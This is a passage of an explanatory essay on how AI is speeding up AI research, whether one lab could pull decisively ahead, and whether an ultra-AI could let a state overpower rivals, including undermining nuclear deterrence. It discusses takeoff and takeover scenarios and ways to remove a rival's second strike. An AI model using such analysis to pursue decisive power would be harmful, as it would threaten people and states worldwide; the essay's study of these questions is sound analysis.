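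Tests with a fixed goal avoid this problem. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, so a real training run is unlikely to become 52 times as fast. The comparison with a person is more informative, and Claude is far ahead on this task.

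Anthropic also had Claude agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) work on an open problem in AI safety, which is how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and recovered 23% of the performance that weak supervision normally loses. The agents recovered 97%, after 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

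Choosing what to work on is probably the hardest part of AI development to automate. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen a poor next step, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the answer with the researcher's choice. This judge preferred Mythos Preview's answer 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' answers only about 20% of the time.

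OpenAI describes a similar division of labour. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day a person worked. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, regardless of how much the agent achieves. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Only a tiny share of the agents' output went to high-level planning.

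Researchers at OpenAI were also running more experiments each than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. They had far more computing power by then, so AI assistance may explain only part of the increase. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to rise less than these figures do, because the hardest tasks to automate will take up more and more of its researchers' time.

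A small independent test also found a gap between engineering and judgement. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, and Anthropic has released stronger models since, but review by the people who know a question best is a harder test than a score that a computer can check.

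### How fast progress has become

The best evidence on pace comes from METR's investigation inside Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there, from August to late October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

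METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. That period begins just before the acceleration that Epoch found, so METR was not simply counting the arrival of reasoning models again. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Its conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks, where success can be clearly defined. Progress on vaguer work, such as judging a rival's intentions, could be slower.

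The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the old rate, Anthropic would have needed about two years to make the progress it made in one. This speedup is smaller than the three years of progress in one year that Davidson and Houlden consider more likely than not in a software explosion.

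The result depends on how METR does the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggests this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

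Unreleased models also make a large difference. METR's data included three that Anthropic had finished training between July and October 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. In September, the writer Ramez Naam had asked in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* why the figures didn't show one, and he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. METR's findings weaken such doubts about Anthropic, but they aren't direct evidence about OpenAI.

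METR is confident that Anthropic had not started to increase its training computing power any faster than before, which rules out one obvious explanation for the acceleration other than AI. It also means that other sources of progress must have sped up by more than the overall rate did. If half of the earlier progress came from larger training runs, for example, and that half continued at the same rate, the other half must have become 2.8 times as fast for overall progress to become 1.9 times as fast.

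METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, and that other causes probably contributed in late 2025. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it alone would have made the pace about 1.7 times the old one. That is less than a doubling, which helps to explain an apparent disagreement with Anthropic. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document published with that model in September, found no sustained doubling of pace caused by AI and, according to Mowshowitz, estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times.

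Anthropic has used a doubling in speed as a marker of dramatic acceleration, so it matters whether the figure is above or below two. In August its public risk report stated that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version that METR read, in which the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97. It judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

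Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins by disclosing that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a reply from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions and accepts that the redactions make them harder to check, but he argues that publishing exactly what drives the speedup might show other developers how to go faster.

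### What researchers expect

Before METR's investigation, most forecasts were lower. In August 2025 METR asked experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, whether the growth of "effective compute" would triple by 2029. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. The median expert gave a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Todd reviewed the evidence in spring 2026 in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and thought an acceleration led by Anthropic might be starting, but that it was too early to tell. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

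The forecasters were not asked about exactly what METR later measured, and METR's range still includes values close to Greenblatt's. But METR's result pointed to faster progress than the forecasters expected, which is a reason for caution about relying on the older forecasts.

Researchers disagree more about what will happen once AI can do research by itself than about whether it will be able to. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from universities and leading AI companies in August and September 2025. Twenty counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. The academics were more doubtful about explosive growth than the company researchers. Company researchers can see unreleased models, so they may know something that the academics do not. But their careers, and often the value of their shares, depend on rapid progress, and it is hard to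 tell from outside whether their access or their incentives matter more.

In September 2026, more than twenty researchers published a joint paper on the pace of AI. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, along with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The Brazilian magazine Exame reported their view that, on some tentative extrapolations, AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. That is close to OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Clark had made a bolder forecast in May, giving a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

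These dates depend largely on one trend. Anthropic calculates that the length of task AI can complete has been doubling about every four months, down from seven, and infers that AI could do tasks lasting weeks in 2027. This assumes that long tasks are hard in the same way as short ones. But a months-long research project also requires noticing when the original question was wrong, and Anthropic's tests of judgement suggest that Claude is weaker at this than at writing code.

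Researchers who expect rapid progress do not necessarily want it. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules the same weekend his company announced its research intern.

### Does each gain lead to a larger one?

The most explicit attempt to answer this is a rough calculation that Cunningham and colleagues published seven weeks before METR's report. They multiply three quantities, two of which can be estimated from past trends. If the product is more than 1, the loop sustains itself.

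The first number is how much algorithms improve when research effort grows. Both seem to have tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set this number at 1. The second is how much more capable a model becomes when algorithms improve. The Epoch index rises by about 6.5 points whenever computing power grows by a factor of 2.7, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power. The third is how much research effort rises when models become more capable, and almost nobody has measured it. For the product of the three to exceed 1, the third number must be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means that each additional point on the index, which is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, has to make research at least 15% more productive.

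Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close the laboratories were by spreading the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. This gives about 9% a point, which is below the threshold even though they think the fourfold figure is too high. They therefore doubt that the loop was self-sustaining over that period, but add that the return on each point has probably been rising.

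The threshold is still too uncertain to tell whether the loop passes it. The same paper lists another estimate of algorithmic progress, in which efficiency improves tenfold each year instead of threefold. Using that estimate and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the loop would already pass. But research effort may also be growing much faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months.

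METR's interviews provide a newer but weak figure for the missing quantity. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If research productivity did double, and the newer model scored less than about five points higher, the gain would pass the 15% test. But the figures come from informal polls and describe people's own tasks rather than the laboratory's output. Individuals report twelvefold gains while the pace has doubled, which suggests that people greatly overestimate the help they get, that most of the time saved is lost to bottlenecks elsewhere, or both.

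METR found no sign of a bottleneck large enough to prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have to take this finding on trust. METR also saw hints that AI working alone would soon contribute more, although AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model without people. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, warns that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or to rule out in advance, and that nearly all the useful evidence depends on what companies choose to release.

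There is plenty of evidence, most of it from the companies themselves, that AI does more of the work of AI development, and fairly good evidence that it has sped up progress at one company. But nobody has shown that each gain in pace produces a larger one. METR's confidence interval for the first increase runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to tell whether the pace has kept rising since, and Anthropic has never held its staff and computing power constant to find out.

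## How far ahead would the first project get?

If one laboratory sets its AI to work on improving AI six months before any rival does, the importance of that lead depends on how much its AI improves in those six months. The size of the resulting lead in capability therefore depends on the returns parameter r, which determines whether each doubling takes less or more time than the one before.

### From months to multiples

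In the earlier illustration, the first doubling takes six months. The rival starts six months later, has the same computing power and copies nothing from the leader. If r is 1, each side doubles every six months, so the leader is always at twice the rival's level. When the leader reaches 1,024 times its starting level, the rival is at 512 times.

If r is 1.5, the leader completes ten doublings in 19.8 months. By then the rival has been going for 13.8 months and has reached only 9.5 times the starting level, so the leader is about 108 times ahead. The leader is only about three times ahead a year after it starts, and about twelve times ahead after eighteen months. Most of the gap opens in the last eight weeks, so a rival that judged the danger by the gap so far would feel fairly safe for most of the race.

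| Returns parameter | Time for the leader's ten doublings | Leader's advantage at that point |
|---|---|---|
| r = 1.5 | 20 months | 108 times |
| r = 1.5, but no doubling takes less than one month | 22 months | 51 times |
| r = 1 | 60 months | 2 times |
| r = 0.7 | 182 months | 1.1 times |

With the one-month minimum, the advantage never exceeds a factor of 64, because a six-month lag amounts to six doublings once both sides double every month. At r = 0.7, the rival nearly catches up without stealing anything, because its six-month lag no longer makes much difference.

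These multiples measure efficiency rather than intelligence, so a 108-fold advantage means the rival would need 108 times as many computers to run an equal research staff. Ord expects self-improvement to widen the gap between a leading AI and one a few months behind, making it more likely that the winner takes everything. Even a single tenfold speedup would make a six-month lead worth five years of progress at the old pace.

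People who argue for racing rely, more than they usually admit, on a small lead in time growing into a huge lead in capability. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, claims both that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage and that China is still in contention. If growth is steady, those claims are in tension, because a rival close enough to be worth racing would be hard to leave far behind. They are compatible only if the leader's advantage can grow in this way.

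### How long past leads lasted

Bostrom compared the leader's head start with the length of the "takeoff", his word for the passage from human-level AI to ultra-AI. To estimate head starts, he looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union competed to develop. The follower was about 49 months behind on the atomic bomb, 36 on the hydrogen bomb, 4 on satellites, 1 on putting a person into space, 4 on intercontinental missiles, and 60 on missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Spies or published work often helped the follower. Older secrets lasted far longer. China kept silk-making to itself for more than two thousand years, and Europeans mastered porcelain only in the eighteenth century.

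A lag of a few months to a few years between projects is longer than a fast takeoff, which Bostrom defined as lasting hours, days or weeks, but shorter than a slow one, which would take many years or decades. In a fast takeoff, the leader would almost certainly finish before any other project began its own. In a slow takeoff, several projects would be under way at the same time, and none would get far enough ahead to dominate the others. A takeoff of intermediate length could have either outcome.

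Bostrom then noted that the leader could pull far ahead even if both projects were in takeoff at once. If a takeoff consists of nine slow months followed by three very fast ones, and the leader starts six months early, its system becomes an ultra-AI three months before the follower's even reaches the fast part. He compared this to two cyclists on a steep hill, where the gap widens as soon as the first one passes the top and starts downhill. The lag should therefore be compared with the fastest part of the takeoff, which may be much shorter than the whole.

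Six cases are a small sample, and the lags don't cluster around a typical value. Three were four months or less, and the other three were at least three years. All six technologies needed factories, launch sites or fissile material, which a follower still had to build or produce after learning the secret. Bostrom thought mathematical discoveries might be a closer parallel. British government cryptographers knew two of the main ideas of public-key encryption in the early 1970s, before academics published them in 1976 and 1978. Modern AI resembles both kinds of case, since a new training method may fit on a page but using it takes a very large data center.

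Being first to develop an ordinary technology has rarely mattered for long. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that Thomas Edison may have won the race for electricity, but his descendants do not rule the world, and every developed country now has electric light. Anyone who expects seed AI to be different has to explain what would stop the technology from spreading in the same way.

### One laboratory against the world

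Robin Hanson doubts that one project could get so far ahead, because it would be tiny compared with everybody else, like Miller's film villain with his private weapons laboratory. In the passage Hanson quotes in his review, Miller adds that the AI must not only win an innovation race against mankind but also finish before mankind completes its next stride.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to out-compete the rest of the world. He made the estimate in a guest contribution to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's book. A reader objected that the team need not match the whole world economy, and that matching the armies of the northern hemisphere might be enough. Christiano answered that even a 1,000-fold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's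 militaries. He also expected most inventors to sell or lease their technology, because it earns more when more people use it.

Yudkowsky took the other side. He and Hanson argued about it on Hanson's blog in late 2008 and in person in June 2011, as LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* records. According to a summary that *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes, Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability" over weeks or hours, after which the AI could soon deliver technologies that would take people decades. Hanson disputes that the increase would be local. Yudkowsky argues that it would be because human researchers, however many there are, cannot redesign their own brains, whereas an AI can use each gain in intelligence to produce the next. If he is right, the number of researchers on each project would be a poor predictor of which one wins.

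The two sides disagree less than they appear to about what a slightly superhuman AI could do. Miller had already conceded the case of an AI just above von Neumann's level, and Yudkowsky later wrote that he was confident about an AI well above that level but less sure about anything lower. They disagree about how quickly an AI would get from just above von Neumann's level to well above it while everyone else is also working.

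Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky foresaw today's AI very well. Hanson expected the first human-level machines to be copies of scanned human brains. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* remarks that this now looks less likely. Yudkowsky has conceded that deep learning improved faster and earlier than the view he defended against Hanson implied. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes describes the typical scenario of that time, in which a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent very quickly. The leading systems have instead come from some of the richest companies in the world.

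That changes Hanson's objection, because the villain in his analogy now owns a large part of the defence industry. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annual revenue at more than $65 billion. By Christiano's arithmetic, a project that could spend that much would need to become about 150 times as productive, rather than 10,000 times. On the accelerating path, it would pass that point during its eighth doubling.

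Grace notes, however, that as long as most of a project's improvement comes from outside it, the outside world is probably improving about as fast. The second and third laboratories would also be running millions of copies of their own AIs. Suppose the leader has a fifth of the world's AI computing power and everyone else has the other four fifths. If its AI is twice as efficient as theirs, they still have twice as much research labour between them. If its AI is 108 times as efficient, the leader has 27 times as much labour as all of them together. Hanson's objection is therefore strong if growth is steady but weak if it accelerates. It is also somewhat weaker than this arithmetic suggests, because competing companies keep secrets and repeat one another's work, so their combined labour achieves less than its total implies.

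The question is still unsettled among people who have studied it for years. In 2019 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project could come to dominate even without a sudden jump, during something like an Industrial Revolution sped up ten to a hundred times. A few months later he decided one of his key arguments was flawed and offered a repaired version in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

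### What shrinks a lead

These calculations all assume that the rival copies nothing. But a model's weights are a computer file, and whoever steals the file gets the result of months of training at once. One of Grace's readers observed that a country leaving a joint nuclear project has to build reactors and find fissile material, while one leaving a joint AI project may only have to steal some thumb drives. If the rival could steal every new model and put it to work within a month, its lag would fall from six months to one. At r = 1.5, the leader's advantage after ten doublings would then be about 7-fold instead of 108-fold.

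A single theft would achieve much less. Suppose the rival draws level by stealing the leader's model after the sixth doubling. If it has a tenth of the leader's computing power, and so improves the model a tenth as fast, the leader will be 14 times ahead again after four more doublings, which take less than two months. A rival with few chips would therefore have to keep stealing to keep up. It may also be slow to use what it steals, because a laboratory can take time to admit that its own approach has lost, and the stolen code may be designed for different computers. Bostrom thought that switching to a rival's better approach could take many months, even for a project that watched the rival closely.

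Slower leaks matter too. Researchers publish their methods, and those who change employers take their know-how with them. Followers also learn where to look from the mere news that something works. In distillation, a follower trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, and it can often get those answers as an ordinary paying customer. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and run, so a state with no laboratory of its own can start from one of these. Followers can also spend less than the leader. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of its research, includes a January 2025 analysis of how the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at one thirtieth of the cost.

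### What preserves a lead

To stay ahead, a leader can keep its best models for its own use. Competitors could then no longer distill them, but the leader would lose revenue that pays for chips. Automating the research would also make it harder for competitors to get the leader's secrets because, as Bostrom noted, a project run by a loyal AI has no disgruntled employees to poach or bribe. He also thought that a large lead might be easier to keep. A laboratory that falls too far behind may no longer understand the leader's discoveries well enough to use them, much as a cyclist who falls too far behind loses the shelter of the riders in front.

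Computing power is harder to copy than ideas, and the United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes racing as a state speeding up its own development and trying to slow its competitors', and the chip restrictions fit the second part of that description. Having less computing power has not yet kept Chinese developers far behind. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about eleven times as much computing power to train GPT-5 as the Chinese company Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, and xAI about 86 times as much for Grok 4. The American figures are speculative, but Kimi K2.5 scored about the same on Epoch's index in January 2026 as Grok 4 had in July 2025.

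Matching last year's results is evidently much cheaper than producing them first. In an intelligence explosion, however, computing power would also determine how many AIs each side could put to work on research, so a shortage of chips could set a follower back far more than it does now.

### The gaps in 2026

Epoch found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months, or 8 points on its index, since January. Closed models are available only through their developers' services. In October 2025, Epoch had put the gap at three months and 7 points. Under the conversion rate that Cunningham and colleagues use, 8 points correspond to about 3.4 times as much computing power.

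The lag seems longer in hacking, one of the skills that armed forces care about most. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI had found lags of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap appeared to be closing. But two closed models had improved by unusually large amounts in April, and AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match them. In October, Epoch's own index of hacking skill put the next version, GLM-5.3,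 six to seven months behind.

Other measurements fall in the same range. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a lag of 5.7 months, based on a study by Lyptus Research. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

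Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, so these figures are also a rough guide to how far behind China is. A direct comparison gives a similar gap, since Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 152 on Epoch's index in April 2026, a level Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. American companies are closer to one another. That spring, the best released models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored within about four points of one another, less than the uncertainty in their scores. The leading project's nearest rival is therefore another American company, so a government that wanted to turn the lead into national power would first have to decide which company or companies to treat as its own.

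A lag in months measures only how long ago a closed model first reached the follower's present level. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) gives an example from another index. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4's score from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already reached 60. We can't infer from the 3.4-month lag how long GLM's developers will need to gain the other nine points.

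Public tests may also make the followers look closer to the leader than they are, because developers can tune their models to do well on them. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If Epoch's estimate of four months were too low by the same factor, the real lag would be nearly eight months. Private tests could overstate the gap, because some testers run open models through outside companies that may not run them properly.

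All of these figures compare publicly available models, so they leave out models that laboratories keep to themselves, such as the three unreleased models in METR's data from Anthropic, and anything either government is building in secret. A follower can also still be dangerous. Epoch reported in late October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

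The figures also come from a period when followers could buy access to most of the leaders' models and people still directed the research. If growth became explosive, the gap in months could stay the same while the gap in capability grew, so each month of lag would correspond to more points. On Epoch's averages, a month corresponded to about 2.3 points in October 2025 and 2 points in May 2026. These averages show no sign of a leader pulling away, but both are rounded, and the second doesn't cover the later models in which METR found the clearest acceleration.

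## Would an ultra-AI let its owner defeat every other state?

A state with the only ultra-AI would have better ideas than its rivals, but it would still have to turn them into military power before those rivals found a way to counter it. Its researchers, human or artificial, would need to develop new weapons or new ways of breaking into computers. Its industry would have to build the weapons in large numbers, and its armed forces would have to learn to use them.

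Karl Mueller, a contributor to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), lists four powers that enthusiasts expect an ultra-AI to give its owner. They are weapons and hacking tools that no other state could resist, defences that could stop a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and the ability to manipulate other countries' politics by controlling information. Hacking and propaganda would probably come first because they need few new factories. The other powers depend on how quickly people or robots can change physical things.

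### How much faster could research go?

MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse think AI would probably produce a century of technological progress in the decade after it matches human researchers. At ten times the historical speed, the first atomic bomb test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. In the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half of the AI experts saw at least an even chance that technological progress would speed up more than tenfold within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

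MacAskill and Moorhouse use the same kind of equation as the growth model for AI research, but they assume that good ideas run out faster. They calculate that a century of progress in ten years would take a 600-fold increase in research effort over the decade. In their cautious forecast, AI's research effort grows ten-million-fold, which is far more than needed.

Research also needs laboratories, technicians and test ranges. To account for this, the two authors give thinking a weight of 0.7 in their equation and physical work and equipment a weight of 0.3. If the physical part stayed fixed, making progress ten times as fast would take about 80 times as much thinking, compared with 22 times if only thinking mattered. The difference is small because, in an equation of this form, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. In practice, engineers have to fire a new rocket engine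 to find out whether it works. Better thinking would replace many of these tests, but probably not all of them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that AI could reuse old data, replace many experiments with simulations, and choose the rest far more carefully. They also point out that a few stagnant fields would not hold down the average rate of progress. But a weapon needs every essential component, so the slowest one to develop determines when it is ready. A missile with superb guidance, for example, can't be used until its engine is finished.

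Most of these delays don't apply to hacking, because an AI can often practise on copies of the target's software. In his chapter of the Perry World House collection, James Fearon considers a state whose AI could remove every intruder from its own systems while disabling its enemy's sensors and communications. This would greatly strengthen the state's conventional forces, at least for a while, though he does not know whether it is realistic. If both sides could hack equally well, he thinks war might even become slightly less likely, because neither could be sure its own equipment would work.

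### How long would the factories take?

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect physical production to take off after the intelligence explosion but to grow more slowly than AI capabilities. In the first stage, AI would direct human workers. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that this could double output per worker, better-run organisations could triple output, and people moving into manual jobs could double it again. Together, these would raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. In the second stage, robots would build more robots and factories, and in the third, nanotechnology would take over. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note, and the separate gains are guesses.

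In the second stage, as MacAskill and Moorhouse describe it, robots would extract materials, make parts, assemble other robots and build new factories and power stations, so the supply of human workers would no longer limit growth. They compare the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person, but expect AI to improve it quickly. Building a power station or high-tech factory still takes one to three years, excluding permit delays, although Tesla's factory in Shanghai took only ten months. If automated factories could copy themselves in two years, and three quarters of them were used to build more, their number would double about every two and a half years.

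Robots might multiply faster than factories. A $100,000 robot that worked almost round the clock could put in five times the hours of an employee earning $50,000. Even if it cost $25,000 a year to run, it would pay for itself in less than six months. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses the American government's figures for what each industry buys from every other to calculate that the output of a fully automated economy would double roughly once a year. For the fastest conceivable rate, MacAskill and Moorhouse point to fruit flies, which can double their total mass in less than a week.

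| Basis of the estimate | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Factories that copy themselves in two years | 2.5 years | 8 years |
| A fully automated economy | 1 year | 3 years and 4 months |
| Robots that pay for themselves | 6 months | 20 months |
| Machines that multiply like fruit flies | 1 week | 3 weeks |

Nobody knows how to build the machines in the last row. The other estimates start only once robots can do nearly all manual work, and they measure general growth rather than finished weapons. The owner of an ultra-AI would therefore need between two and eight years to increase its industry tenfold, and its rivals could watch it build many of the new factories.

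The country with the first ultra-AI might not have the fastest-growing industry either. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that authoritarian states could reinvest more of their output and ignore environmental rules. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by MacAskill and Davidson, discusses whether such a state could lose the race to human-level AI but still become the dominant industrial power.

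### Would the inventor make the best use of it?

Armed forces also have to adopt what the factories produce. Fearon imagines an AI with a brilliant plan for coordinating swarms of drones. People would still have to make thousands of small decisions about how to produce the drones and how the forces should use them. Officers and officials want different things from these decisions, and each knows facts that the others do not. An ultra-AI could give excellent advice, but it might not persuade an admiral to give up his ships. Horowitz (2026) adds that there can be "trust gaps", periods when AI works better than its users believe and they are slow to rely on it.

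Many analysts conclude that the advantage will go to the state that spreads AI most widely through its economy and armed forces. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) argues that American security officials are preparing for a sprint to human-level AI, when the real contest is the long process of bringing the technology into everyday use. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding takes a similar view, based on the history of Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan. According to Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), he found that technological leadership depended less on breakthrough inventions than on a country's ability to spread them.

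Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five races between the United States and China. Two of them are to bring AI into national security organisations and into the economy, and a country could lose both even if it were first to human-level AI. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that a country that copes well with AI accidents and misuse could overtake the initial winner.

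People who hold this view disagree about who is ahead. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) told American senators that China's ability to spread technology was far below that of a scientific superpower. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) suggests that China may already be years ahead in putting AI to work in factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. If analysts cannot agree on which country is better at diffusion, diffusion will be hard to use to predict who would win.

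The historical evidence also comes from technologies that people had to learn to use. An ultra-AI might do much of the learning itself, by redesigning factories, writing training manuals and operating the machines. The diffusion view is therefore a better guide to human-level AI, or to a slow explosion, than to an ultra-AI that arrives within a year or two. A state that could disarm its rivals with one secret weapon also would not need to spread AI through its economy first. Whether such a weapon is possible depends mainly on whether it could overcome nuclear deterrence.

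### Could it overcome nuclear deterrence?

A state with an ultra-AI might well overpower countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed protector. Nuclear powers are much harder to defeat, because they can destroy an enemy's cities without first beating its army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side may win because it cares more. In his view, neither a larger economy nor better conventional weapons would change this, even if an ultra-AI supplied them.

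Deterrence depends on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the former White House technology official Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment described three ways an attacker could remove this ability. It could destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the communications that the rival's leaders use to order a launch, or build defences that stop the rival's missiles in flight.

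Submarines are the hardest nuclear weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, the oceans are noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. An AI might combine faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, then send underwater drones to follow whatever it detected. It could search for missile launchers on land in a similar way. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that a reliable way to find submarines could make a state less confident that it could retaliate. But the state could jam the sensors or use decoys that play recordings of submarines. Fearon reports a suggestion that the great powers could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemies could not follow them.

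The attacker also has to destroy nearly everything at the same moment. Suppose a country has 10 submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 33% chance of destroying them all. Even at 99.9% each, there is about a 10% chance of retaliation. Winter-Levy says that a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. The chances might not be independent, since a method that finds one submarine may find the rest, but then the attack would rely on one method that nobody had ever used in a war. Fearon thinks the attacker could not reliably calculate its chance of success, because thousands of steps would have to work together and it could never rehearse them.

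An attacker who targeted command systems would not have to search for weapons. Fearon proposes separating these systems more rigorously from outside networks and protecting radio messages with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. He adds that disabling communications would only work temporarily, so the attacker would also have to bomb the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered.

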